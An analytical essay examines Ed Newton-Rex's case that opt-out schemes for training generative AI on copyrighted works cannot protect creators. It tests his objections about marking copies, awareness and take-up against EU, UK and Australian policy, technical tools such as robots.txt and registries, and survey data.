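# Ed Newton-Rex's argument that generative AI opt-out schemes are unworkable

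## The argument and the laws it opposes

Developers train generative AI models on very large collections of text, images, music and film, and other people own the copyright in much of that material. Developers have to copy the works into a dataset before a model can learn from them. Copyright law usually requires anyone who wants to copy a work to first get permission from the rights holder, who owns the copyright but may not have created the work. An opt-out scheme reverses that rule by allowing developers to train on a work unless its rights holder objects. An opt-in scheme allows training only after the rights holder agrees, usually through a licence.

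Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive, has argued since 2024 that opt-out schemes cannot protect creators and that lawmakers should reject them. EU copyright law has included one since 2019. The UK government proposed one in December 2024 and backed away from it in March 2026. A similar plan leaked from the Australian government in September 2026.

In practice, the two rules differ in the effect of doing nothing. Under ordinary copyright, a novelist who has never heard of AI training keeps the right to refuse it, while under an opt-out scheme the novelist's silence counts as consent. Newton-Rex (2024) points out in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that copyright in countries like the UK arises automatically when someone creates a work and fixes it in a material form. The owner doesn't have to file anything or meet a deadline, as they would under an opt-out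 scheme.

### The European model

The EU's scheme is part of its 2019 copyright directive, which has two text and data mining (TDM) exceptions that let people copy works for computer analysis without a licence. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions doing scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers, provided they have lawful access to the work and the rights holder has not expressly reserved its use "in an appropriate manner". For material on the open web, the reservation must be machine-readable. Lawyers call this kind of opt-out a rights reservation.

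When a developer's crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and collects their content, reaches a photographer's public website, the developer may copy the photographs without paying if the site carries no machine-readable reservation of rights. The developer may keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires. If the photographer has reserved the rights, the exception does not cover the photographs, and the developer needs a licence to copy them.

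Opt-out schemes understandably appeal to lawmakers. A developer can hardly negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages, many of whom may not mind their work being used, and those who do mind keep their legal rights as long as they opt out. Newton-Rex argues that this requirement to opt out is unworkable.

The directive predates the boom in generative AI, and lawyers still disagree about how far Article 4 covers it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 strongly suggests that it does apply. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations. That duty took effect in August 2025. In a Substack post, also titled *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex expects legal battles over the Act's meaning but complains that AI companies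 already treat it as permission to train on anything not opted out. He calls it a terrible law for rights holders and urges other countries not to copy it. His criticism is slightly misdirected, since the exception itself dates from the 2019 directive and the Act added a duty to honour objections. But for a rights holder who has not objected, the two laws together have the effect he describes.

### Newton-Rex's texts and his thesis

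Newton-Rex ran the audio team at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned in November 2023 because the company maintained that training on copyrighted works without permission was "fair use", an American defence to copyright infringement. He then founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies whose training data is licensed. He therefore knows first-hand how developers assemble training data. He also has a stake in the outcome, since Fairly Trained exists to promote licensing.

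Newton-Rex has made the case several times. The fullest version is the paper of November 2024, which sets out ten numbered objections over eight pages. He condensed it into an article for the trade publication Music Business Worldwide, and the Substack post is in turn a version of a condensed article. The post is undated, but it describes the UK government as "reportedly" favouring an opt-out, so it predates the government's official confirmation on 17 December 2024. It is angrier than the paper and adds some points, including the attack on the AI Act. An article in the Guardian followed in January 2025, while the UK was consulting on its plan, and he published model answers that others could use in their responses. He gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 2 December 2025. In September 2026 he made the argument again in the press, this time about Australia.

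Newton-Rex makes two independent claims. The first is that no opt-out scheme lets rights holders remove their works from training. The paper extends this to "any hypothetical future opt-out schemes", and he writes in the Substack post that all such schemes fail, "either real or hypothetical". The second is that even a scheme that gave rights holders real control would be unfair, because it would put the work of opting out on them.

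Newton-Rex argues that opt-out schemes fail at each of the three steps needed to keep a rights holder's work out of AI training. First, rights holders must mark every copy of the work, including copies on websites they do not control. Second, they must learn that the scheme exists and use it in time. Third, their choice must take effect in the models that developers build and sell.

The claim that opt-out schemes are unworkable is a very strong one. A list of faults in today's tools, however long, cannot show that every possible tool must fail. To show that, Newton-Rex needs a reason that also applies to schemes nobody has built yet, and he really tries to give one only in his objection about copies. The claim also depends heavily on what it means to opt out "successfully". If it means that no copy of the work ends up in a training set, a scheme that caught nine copies in ten would fail the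 test, though plenty of rights holders might still want it.

Newton-Rex argues that opt-outs are unfair because AI companies get the benefits of training, while rights holders do the paperwork and then face a model that competes with the work it was trained on. He accepts that opt-outs are sometimes reasonable, and the Substack post mentions organ donation, pension contributions and marketing emails. They can make sense where people who fail to opt out aren't harmed, or where everyone affected gets a clear and meaningful chance to say no, such as the unsubscribe link in a marketing email. AI training, he says, harms people who don't opt out, and there is no comparable point at which anyone asks them.

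This reasoning assumes that rights holders were entitled to refuse permission. Someone who believes that the law already allows training without a licence will see an opt-out scheme as a concession to rights holders, and as better than nothing even if it is inconvenient. Newton-Rex, by contrast, calls an opt-out "the desired outcome for AI companies, not a compromise". The two sides start from different baselines, so better opt-out technology would not settle their disagreement.

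### The United Kingdom proposes an opt-out and drops it

British copyright law already had an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, allow data mining with no opt-out, or allow it unless rights holders opt out, with rules requiring developers to be more open about their training data. The government preferred the fourth option, which closely resembles the EU's approach.

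The political leader of the campaign against the government's preferred plan was Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords (Stan, 2026, *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia*). Newton-Rex organised two protests, a silent album that over 1,000 musicians supported and an empty book to which 10,000 writers put their names. On 18 March 2026 the government published its report, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said it no longer had a preferred option.

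The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Among respondents who stated a preference, 81% chose mandatory licensing, about 3% chose the government's plan, the opt-out exception, and some 16% gave other answers. Stan gives the 3% as a share of all the people who responded, more than 10,000 of them, but not everyone stated a preference, so the share of all responses is lower. The government's plan had a few hundred supporters at most.

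Anyone could respond, however, so these figures are not poll results. The government's report says that many responses followed templates, and Newton-Rex had published one of them. The figures therefore reflect how well the creative industries mobilised as well as what people thought. Antony Walker of techUK, a trade group for technology companies, complained to the Guardian that rights holders had shouted the debate down very effectively. The figures do show that hardly anyone was willing to write in to support the opt-out. They are weak evidence of what rights holders who never responded think, and they have no bearing on whether an opt-out scheme would work.

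Newton-Rex's side stopped the opt-out but did not win the licensing requirement that 81% of respondents had wanted. The government chose no replacement for its abandoned plan, so the older law stays in place, with its narrow exception for non-commercial research.

### Australia's plan

For a while, Australia seemed the country least likely to try this. Technology companies had lobbied for a text and data mining exception there, with support from Scott Farquhar of the software company Atlassian, but the government refused in October 2025. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said in a radio interview about the refusal, transcribed by her department, that the government had been clear from the outset that it would not weaken copyright. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further. He said in a speech, quoted in another of the department's transcripts, that artists must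 control whether companies build or train AI on their work, and at what price.

Two months later, on 15 September, the independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential documents in the Senate that pointed the other way. They contained screenshots of a government consultation proposal called "AI on Australian Terms". According to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026), the government was considering two options:

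- Once an AI company had struck paid deals with enough rights companies, it could train on all Australian material that nobody had protected.
- AI companies would sign deals with rights holders' organisations and collecting societies, the bodies that license works and collect fees on behalf of many creators at once. Those deals would also cover the work of people in the same industry who had never joined.

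Under either option, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on" and said it was exactly what the government had ruled out.

That is a fair description of the default, but the plan involves money, unlike the EU's Article 4, and this difference matters for Newton-Rex's argument. A rights holder who stays silent gets nothing under Article 4 but might get a share of a fee under the option built on collecting societies. The option built on a quota of deals is less generous, and Information Age mentions no payment for creators whom those deals leave out. Payment would answer the part of the fairness claim about who gains, but it would not help a musician who wants to refuse and cannot find every copy of a song to protect.

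Newton-Rex and Kidron both spoke to the Guardian later that month to warn Australia against an opt-out scheme. "It will take just a moment for people to understand this is not fair," Stan quotes Newton-Rex as saying. He was making the fairness claim without the technical argument, and fairness is probably easier to campaign on. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders' groups made the technical argument in an open letter to Albanese on 19 October. They objected to making people opt out through "burdensome registries or unworkable technical means", gave the example of robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers may visit, and said that opt-outs had failed in practice in the EU. The signatories sell licences, so they have an interest in keeping the permission rule.

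OpenAI's vice-president of global policy reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training its models in Australia while copyright law remained an obstacle. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied that his organisation wanted training to happen in Australia and would negotiate a price for it.

By early November, Anne Twomey, a constitutional scholar at the University of Sydney, had warned that letting AI companies scrape copyrighted material could, depending on how the law was drafted, amount to the government acquiring property, which the Australian constitution allows only on just terms. Bledsoe (2026) reports her warning in *WTF now?! #59*, a newsletter on copyright and the arts, along with a proposal from academics at UNSW Sydney called Copyright Plus. The proposal combines transparency, fair payment and enforcement with an opt-out mechanism. It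 aims to strengthen the position of artists, so support for an opt-out does not come only from AI companies and the governments trying to attract them.

The government had still not published any legislative text. On 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups, wrote to Albanese that it understood the options to include statutory licensing, extended collective licensing (deals that also bind non-members) and licensing quotas.

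A parliamentary committee on AI then tabled its final report on 24 November. According to Bledsoe's (2026) summary in *WTF now?! #62*, the committee wanted AI companies to train their models in Australia under stronger copyright law, and its first priority was permission before use. That priority is hard to reconcile with either of the leaked options. Pocock dissented and asked for a three-year pause on copyright reform. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, reads the same report as a move towards payment more than permission. One recommendation asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply, but the committee did not explain how the payments would work. Bansal notes that a payment scheme assumes training can go ahead once the developer has paid.

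The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. In early December 2026 it was still consulting, and Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027.

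## Marking every copy of a work

Newton-Rex, who composes for choirs, used his own music to explain the problem of copies to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). He sells sheet music in shops and online, and choirs buy it, perform it and sometimes record and broadcast the performance. "I have no say in when these broadcasts and recordings go out," he said. The choirs don't contact him, so he never gets a chance to opt a recording out of training.

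Suppose he puts the score of one such piece on his own website and sells it through an online shop. A choir buys the score, records the piece and posts the recording on its site. A radio station broadcasts a concert performance and keeps it in an online archive. An audience member uploads a clip to a video platform, and a singer posts a photo of a page of the score. All of these are copies of his composition, but he controls only his own website, and the copies elsewhere are downstream copies. His real catalogue is more scattered. In his 2024 paper, Newton-Rex lists audio on eight services and websites, and sheet music on MuseScore, on Medium, on his own site and with two publishers. He adds that there are probably other places he has forgotten.

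A developer who collects any of these copies needs some way to find out that the composer objects.

### Rules attached to a web address

The most common method is robots.txt. When OpenAI introduced a crawler called GPTBot in 2023, site owners could keep it out with two lines, which appear in MediaPost's *OpenAI Releases GPTBot Web Crawler That Marketers Can Block*:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
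```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash on the second stands for every page on the site. Owners can also block only part of a site. Google told the World Intellectual Property Organization that its control, Google-Extended, can cover a whole site, some directories or a single page.

Even the narrowest of these rules applies to a web address, which is why Newton-Rex calls such opt-outs "location-based". If he adds the two lines to his own site, they cover the score there but not the copies held by the shop, the choir and the radio station, because each of those organisations writes its own robots.txt file. He could ask them all to block AI crawlers, but they might not want to, and a rule for the whole site would also cover other people's music. Social media users often have no control, according to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that backed the UK's opt-out plan in an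 April 2025 report.

AI companies accept much of this. In a position paper for a workshop on AI crawlers, OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears. In May 2024 the company announced Media Manager, a tool that was supposed to identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video and apply creators' preferences wherever the works appeared (VentureBeat, *OpenAI will release a Media Manager tool in 2025*). OpenAI had not released it by January 2025, and *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who didn't think it had been a priority. The delay is therefore weak evidence that such a tool is impossible, since OpenAI may hardly have tried to build it.

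CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, is more optimistic. Its 2025 briefing *AI and Copyright* calls the cost of opting out "negligible" for rights holders and an opt-out mechanism "technically practical and achievable". Its examples are robots.txt, Google's and Apple's extensions of it, and the blocking tools that the web services company Cloudflare offers its customers. These are all tools for people who run websites. CCIA's case is a good one for a newspaper whose articles are mostly on its own domain, but the briefing doesn't discuss copies on other people's sites.

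### Labels inside the file

A unit-based opt-out attaches to the file itself, usually as metadata, information stored alongside the picture or sound. The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, includes a field that a rights holder can set to allow or refuse generative AI training. If Newton-Rex labels the PDF of his score and the shop posts that PDF unchanged, the refusal goes with it, which is an advantage over robots.txt.

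The label is easy to lose, though. Newton-Rex points out that X removes the camera metadata from images when users upload them, and the Tony Blair Institute agrees that many hosting services strip metadata. Plain text has no place to store metadata. Converting a work to another medium also creates a new file with new metadata. When the choir sings from the labelled score, whoever edits the recording decides what labels it carries, and a phone adds the metadata to the singer's photo, without Newton-Rex handling either file.

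CCIA makes the same criticism of metadata. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on the group's blog, Boniface de Champris (2026) argues that people can alter metadata, that services routinely strip it and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. He concludes that the EU should not require developers to follow metadata opt-outs. He wants the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, to improve established protocols such as robots.txt instead. That may be sensible for developers, but it would leave Newton-Rex with a tool that cannot cover the choir's recording.

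The European Commission has been trying to decide which opt-outs AI developers should recognise. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to follow robots.txt, protocols from standards bodies, and other widely adopted protocols that are "generally agreed" through EU-level discussions. In early 2026 the Commission asked for views on which protocols belong in the last group. According to de Champris, participants disagreed at the first workshop in June, and the Commission delayed the second. Of the seven candidates, he objects most to TDMRep, which French publishers developed, and a protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group.

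His account is partisan, and he complains that the Commission shut technology trade associations out of the workshops. But the lack of agreement is plausible. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques to publishers who want to opt out, which suggests that no single technique works everywhere.

### Searching the dataset for the work

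The remaining approach is to look for the work itself, regardless of its address or label. Rights holders would register their works in an opt-out registry, a central list that developers check before training. Automatic content recognition (ACR) software would reduce each registered work to a fingerprint, a short numerical summary of features such as the strongest frequencies at each moment of a recording. A developer would then fingerprint every file in its dataset, compare the results with the registry and delete the matches. In principle, this could find the choir's recording without any help from the choir.

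Newton-Rex rejects this idea. He says ACR would miss modified versions of a work, bootleg recordings of concerts, and works that move from one medium to another, such as screenshots of text. It would also miss works within larger works, such as the composition within a recording, the lyrics of a song or the dialogue in a film.

For a choral composer, the most important case is the composition within a recording. Ordinary audio fingerprinting recognises a particular recording, often despite considerable noise. Two choirs singing the same piece produce different recordings, so a fingerprint of one will generally not match the other. If Newton-Rex has registered only the score, there is no audio to compare.

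He is right about that kind of software, but his claim that ACR would catch "none of these" is too broad for matching technology in general. Researchers have worked for years on recognising cover versions by comparing melody and harmony, and YouTube's Content ID system can match some melodies as well as recordings. Screenshots are probably his weakest example, because software can extract the text from an image and search for it. Loose arrangements are much harder to match, partly because people disagree about when an arrangement stops being the same piece.

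Newton-Rex cites no tests of ACR, so it is unclear how many mistakes it would make across a whole training set. As a made-up example, suppose the software finds 90% of the performances of registered pieces and wrongly flags one unrelated recording in a thousand. In a dataset of ten million recordings, it would throw out about 10,000 by mistake. A developer could tolerate that much more easily than YouTube could tolerate wrongly removing 10,000 videos, so the developer could set the software to flag doubtful matches. But if fifty choirs had recorded a registered piece, about five of the recordings would still get through, which is too many if opting out has to cover every copy.

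### The Tony Blair Institute's reply

The institute's report contains the fullest answer to the problem of copies, but it first concedes that the web is organised by address while copyright works are not, which it calls the "fundamental problem with opt-outs". A recording of a song involves rights in the songwriting, the performance and the recording, and the address of a copy doesn't show who owns any of them. The report also reproduces the start of Newton-Rex's own robots.txt file, which blocks several crawlers by name.

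The institute's solution is to give developers a duty to check. A developer that found a work on a site with no opt-out would still have to make sure that the rights holder had not opted it out elsewhere. The institute's main example is the Do Not Train registry built by Spawning, an AI company. Artists use it to tag copies of their work around the web, and developers run Spawning's software to check each address against the registry, which the institute says takes one line of code. To find the copies, the institute suggests Content ID and Copyscape, a service that searches the web for copied text. It expects AI agents to take over this search soon.

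This answers part of the objection. Newton-Rex writes that opt-outs "only work for web domains you control", but he could add the choir's page to such a registry without controlling the choir's site. Somebody would still have to find the page first.

| Copy of the choral piece | Who controls the page | What could reach it under the institute's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the composer's site | Newton-Rex | His own robots.txt rule |
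| Score in an online shop | The shop | A registry entry, since he knows where it is |
| Choir's recording | The choir | A registry entry, if he hears about the recording |
| Broadcast in a radio archive | The radio station | A registry entry, if he finds the archive page |
| Concert clip on a video platform | The platform and the uploader | Content ID, if the platform is YouTube and the software can match the performance |
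| Photo of a page of the score | The platform and the singer | A registry entry, if an image search finds the photo |

The tools for finding copies are less helpful to a composer than the institute implies. Copyscape might find the words of the piece but not the music. Content ID compares videos on YouTube with reference files that rights holders supply. It doesn't search the choir's website or another developer's dataset, and in this example the choir made the recording that would serve as the reference. The plan would probably find the shop's copy and any well-known recordings, but it could easily miss an amateur choir's upload. The institute gives no figures for how many copies the plan would find.

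It argues that the tools "do not need to check every possible copy" and need only identify the original rights holder and their preferences. But a developer with an unlabelled recording must identify the piece before looking up the composer, which brings back the matching problem. A registry would also need a rule for recordings whose owners disagree, for instance when the choir allows training but the composer doesn't.

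The institute doesn't think perfect protection is a reasonable demand. It says that nobody has a right to "the perfect internet for their economic interests", and that material on the open web is always hard to protect from copying.

### New crawlers and the October 2026 signal

Newton-Rex also argues that opt-outs fail even on sites the rights holder controls. A rule that names GPTBot does not stop other crawlers. New AI companies launch crawlers and established ones replace theirs, so a list of blocked crawlers is soon out of date, and a new crawler can copy a site before the owner knows the crawler exists. He limits this objection to schemes that let rights holders accept some AI companies and refuse others. A single refusal of all generative AI training could avoid the problem.

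Four companies have now backed something close to that. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the IETF's AI Preferences working group, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
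Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a purpose where robots.txt normally names a crawler. The rest disallows AI training on the whole site except the press kit. Every participating company would look for the same rule, so a site owner would no longer need a separate rule for each company.

The working group already had its own draft for this, the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), which adds the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. Kelley's version has a practical advantage because it keeps the existing grammar of robots.txt. Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise (Sasson, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, 2026), whereas many crawlers already in use could read an ordinary rule with a new name.

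The signal did not yet work anywhere when it was announced. Microsoft plans to honour it from 1 February 2027 and Google from early 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the draft has no formal standing at the IETF, which lets anyone submit a draft and receives more than 1,000 a year. She thinks it could still become the standard in practice because of who supports it. Site owners would still have to block other companies' crawlers by name unless those companies join. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and says the company's existing crawler controls will remain.

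The change also creates new work for people who have already opted out. Sasson warns that no existing robots.txt rule counts as the new signal, not even a wildcard rule addressed to all crawlers. Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027. Site owners who relied on those tags and miss the news will lose their opt-out at Microsoft. Newton-Rex complained about this kind of change, although the new system should be simpler once it is running.

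For the choral piece, the signal would replace the list of crawlers on Newton-Rex's own site with one rule. It would change nothing for the choir's recording, the radio archive or the photo. His comments on Australia's plan, reported by Stan, came a month before the announcement and so don't address it, but his 2024 objection about copies still applies to it.

### Visibility in search

Newton-Rex wrote in 2024 that rights holders who opt out of AI training "opt out of being findable on the internet". He reasoned that AI companies with search products crawl the web for both search and training, and that existing opt-outs offered only a yes or a no.

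This claim was wrong about Google Search when he made it. Google already had Google-Extended, which lets a site refuse to have its content used to train Gemini models. According to Google's documentation, quoted by Search Engine Journal, the control doesn't affect whether a site appears in Google Search or how high it ranks. Rijo reports that the new signal won't affect rankings in Google or Bing either. A choir director who searches for Newton-Rex's music should still find his site after he opts out.

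Newton-Rex has a stronger case on AI answers. The Tony Blair Institute observed in 2025 that the same crawler powers Google Search and the AI summaries that appear above the results, so a site that blocked the crawler to avoid the summaries would also leave search. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a binding requirement on Google, which began testing a separate control for AI features in search, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

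At Google, however, a publisher who only wants to refuse training will also disappear from Gemini answers that cite web pages. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, in which Gemini looks up web pages to help answer a question, and Rijo reports that Google will treat the new signal the same way. This could matter a lot to a news site whose readers increasingly ask a chatbot, though it may not matter much to a composer.

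Cooper criticizes Kelley's draft for having no matching preference for search. The working group has mostly agreed on a definition of search, so a site could in principle use the same kind of rule to allow search while refusing training. She finds the omission notable because the companies behind the signal include the two that run almost the entire web search market.

### Works that never pass through a website

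Newton-Rex's last objection here concerns smart glasses. Meta sells Ray-Ban glasses with cameras and a microphone, and it confirmed in 2024 that it may train AI on images that wearers ask its assistant to analyse. If a singer wearing the glasses asks the assistant about a marking in the score, Meta receives a picture of the page. The picture has no web address for a robots.txt rule to cover, it doesn't carry any label from the original PDF, and Kelley's signal would not help either.

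A registry might still protect a score photographed with Meta's glasses, because Meta would hold the picture and could compare it with registered scores. Newton-Rex is right that the opt-outs in common use don't work against the glasses, but whether every possible scheme would fail depends on how good matching becomes. He shows that the glasses sell well and cites a forecast of rapid growth, but he doesn't estimate how many copyrighted works reach training sets this way. An opt-in rule would make the score no easier to recognise, but it would require Meta to leave out copyrighted material it had no permission to use, so Meta rather than the composer would bear the consequences of failing to recognise the score.

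## Learning of the scheme and using it

Even a tool that could find every copy of a work would help only people who had heard of it and used it before training began. Newton-Rex thinks most rights holders miss the chance to opt out, and he told the Lords committee that this objection was, if anything, more important than the one about copies. He argues that few people use the existing opt-outs, although nearly all creators say in polls that AI companies should have to ask permission. From this he infers that most of those who would object don't know that they can, or don't know how.

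### The figures behind the argument

One of Newton-Rex's figures comes from Stability AI, his former employer. In September 2023 the company launched Stable Audio, a music generator trained on recordings from AudioSparx, a stock music library. AudioSparx let its members opt out, and Newton-Rex writes that only 10% did. In December 2025 he told the Lords committee that he had once run an opt-out scheme at an AI company, almost certainly this one, and that fewer than 10% of those eligible had opted out. "They missed the email or were not quite sure of the implications," he said. He ran the scheme, so his explanation deserves some weight, but he didn't say how many members missed the email and how many read it and were happy to stay in.

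Udemy, a marketplace for online courses, gave its teachers a limited period in 2024 to opt their courses out of AI training. According to a 404 Media report that Newton-Rex cites, many teachers heard about the opt-out only after it had closed.

For the web as a whole he relies on Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for a large share of the world's sites. *Declare your AIndependence*, by Cloudflare engineers Bocharov, Vargas and colleagues, reported in July 2024 that AI bots were blocked by 40% of the ten most visited sites on the network, 16% of the top 100 and 2.98% of the top million. Newton-Rex cites these figures as evidence of how few sites use robots.txt, but they include any site that "took measures to block or challenge" the bots. The bots had also visited only about 39% of the top million sites that June, so many owners had little reason to react.

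Most of the opinion figures come from music. In a 2024 poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said AI developers must ask copyright holders for permission before using their works, and 93% wanted payment. Newton-Rex says polls of authors and visual artists give roughly the same results.

### Blocking rates since 2024

The Cloudflare table appeared in the post that announced a free one-click block for all of the company's customers, so it describes the web before that block existed. A year later, Cloudflare (2025) reported that more than a million customers had turned the block on, but it didn't say what share of its customers that was.

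More recent counts come from Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, and from three companies that sell web-scraping tools: Thunderbit (2026), Zyte, in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), and HasData, in its *AI crawler block index*. Tobitt (2026) reported a separate count of news sites in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*, for the trade publication Press Gazette.

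| Count | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bocharov and colleagues, June 2024 | Top 10,000 on Cloudflare | 8.9% blocked or challenged AI bots |
| Calvano, July 2025 | Top 1,000 | Almost 21% had a robots.txt rule for GPTBot |
| Thunderbit, 2026 | 7,248 of the top 10,000 | 20.3% blocked at least one AI crawler |
| HasData | Top 10,000 | 10.3% blocked at least one AI crawler |
| Zyte, 2026 | Top sites | 12.7% blocked AI crawlers by name, and another 27.2% blocked all bots |
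| Tobitt, January 2026 | Almost 100 top UK and US news sites | 79% blocked at least one training crawler |

These figures don't form a clear trend, because each count uses a different sample and definition of blocking. Zyte's 27.2% is especially hard to interpret because those site owners blocked every bot, perhaps without thinking about AI. Still, most leading sites outside the news business do not single out AI crawlers.

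Both sides have cited earlier versions of the news figure. In February 2025 CCIA supported its case for opt-outs with a finding that 48% of leading news sites were blocking OpenAI's crawler in late 2023. That finding comes from the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*, which covered the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. Newton-Rex argued that people miss the chance to opt out, citing a finding that more than 40% of top English-language news sites blocked no AI crawlers in February 2024. Tobitt reported that 61 of 106 sites were blocking at least one then, which leaves 45 (42%) blocking none.

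The two findings are compatible. CCIA shows that a publisher can use robots.txt, and Newton-Rex shows that many well-resourced publishers had not done so more than a year after ChatGPT came out. By January 2026 the share blocking none had fallen to about 21%, so much of the low take-up he saw among large publishers was due to delay.

Some publishers have chosen not to block AI crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many of these sites belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

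### From low take-up to ignorance

The AudioSparx figure looks damning beside the Australian and New Zealand poll. If 95 of every 100 creators want developers to ask first and only 10 opt out, developers will use the work of at least 85 people without the consent they wanted. That number could reach 90 if the 10 who opt out include the five who didn't mind.

But the two numbers come from different groups of creators. The 95% were songwriters, composers and publishers giving their views on AI training in general. The 10% were members of a stock library, who already supplied music for other people's projects, and they were responding to one particular deal.

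Wanting to be asked is also different from wanting to refuse. Reema Selhi of DACS, a society that represents visual artists, told the Lords committee that 84% of the 1,000 artists it surveyed would license their works for payment. AudioSparx members were offered a share of revenue. If they felt as the DACS artists did, about 16 in 100 would not have agreed. Ten in 100 opted out, which leaves a shortfall of about six rather than 85. This comparison is rough too, since visual artists aren't library musicians and a revenue share may pay very little, but it does show that the AudioSparx figure is weak evidence that members were unaware of the scheme. The DACS result gives much less support to a scheme like the EU's Article 4, which pays rights holders nothing.

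Inertia is another explanation for low take-up. Some people hear about an opt-out and mean to use it but never do. Newton-Rex accepts this, and adds that others wait because they don't understand the consequences. This is slightly at odds with his unqualified statement that take-up is low because "people don’t realise they can opt out", but it doesn't weaken his conclusion much, since people who put off opting out haven't meaningfully consented either. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because publicity can tell people about the scheme but won't do much to stop them putting it off.

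Liu and colleagues provide better evidence because they asked the same people what they wanted and what they knew. They surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. More than 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers from their sites, but 59%, or 119 artists, had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, 75% of those who hadn't heard of it said they were likely to use it. That makes between 85 and 90 people, a little over 40% of the sample, who wanted to opt out but hadn't known about the main way to do it.

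This is good support for Newton-Rex, though the figure is about half of the 85 in 100. The true figure may be lower, because people often don't do what they tell a survey they will do. The sample also leans towards artists who worry about AI. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, and well over half of the sample used Glaze, a tool that members of the research team had developed to protect artwork from AI imitation. But most of these motivated artists had never heard of robots.txt, so awareness is unlikely to be higher among other artists.

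Even among the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

The researchers then checked 1,182 artists' websites, taken from the member lists of two American associations. About a fifth used Squarespace, which offers a switch for refusing AI crawlers, and 17% of those artists had turned it on. Another 9% or so paid for Wix, which lets customers edit robots.txt, and none of them had blocked an AI crawler. Across both groups, roughly 42 of 355 sites had opted out, or 12%. This is close to the AudioSparx figure, although these artists were not offered a share of revenue for staying in.

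### Developers who expect the opposite

Many developers have told the UK government that too many people would opt out. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites several makers of large models who argue that opting out could become so easy that a copyright exception with an opt-out would have little practical effect. Creators' groups predicted that opting out would be hard and that most works would stay available. Each forecast suits the group that made it, since the developers wanted an exception with no opt-out and the creators wanted no exception. The government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* calls the extent of opt-outs "a key uncertainty" and doesn't choose between the two forecasts.

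A fairly small number of publishers could remove much of the data AI developers most want by opting out, while the great majority of individual creators stay in. Both sides could then be right, because developers would find the scheme too strict and it would still fail the people Newton-Rex is most worried about. He cites a 2024 finding by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, that sites had restricted 25% of the data from the highest-quality sources in some AI training sets but only 5% of all the data. HasData likewise found that 56.4% of news publishers blocked an AI crawler, more than five times the rate for top sites in general.

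### The work of opting out

A creator who does hear about a scheme then has to use it. Newton-Rex says no tool would let him withdraw his whole scattered catalogue at once, and he would have to repeat the process for every new piece he publishes.

Creators also have to opt out before a training run begins, but developers start runs on their own schedules and don't announce the dates. Udemy's opt-out, by contrast, had a closing date that its teachers could have known about. Newton-Rex points out that anyone who hasn't opted out when a run starts has to wait for the next one, which may be a year or more away. A songwriter who wants six months to think about generative AI may find that a developer has trained on her songs in the meantime.

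All of this is hardest on small creators, who have no legal department to watch for new schemes. The UK government reached a similar view in its impact assessment, where it expected the opt-out to impose higher compliance costs on rights holders than any other option it considered. Rights holders would have to learn how the scheme works (even if they then decide not to use it), set up the reservation, update it and monitor whether developers obey it. The time spent on this would be a larger share of costs for firms with fewer than ten people, which make up 93% of firms in Britain's creative industries.

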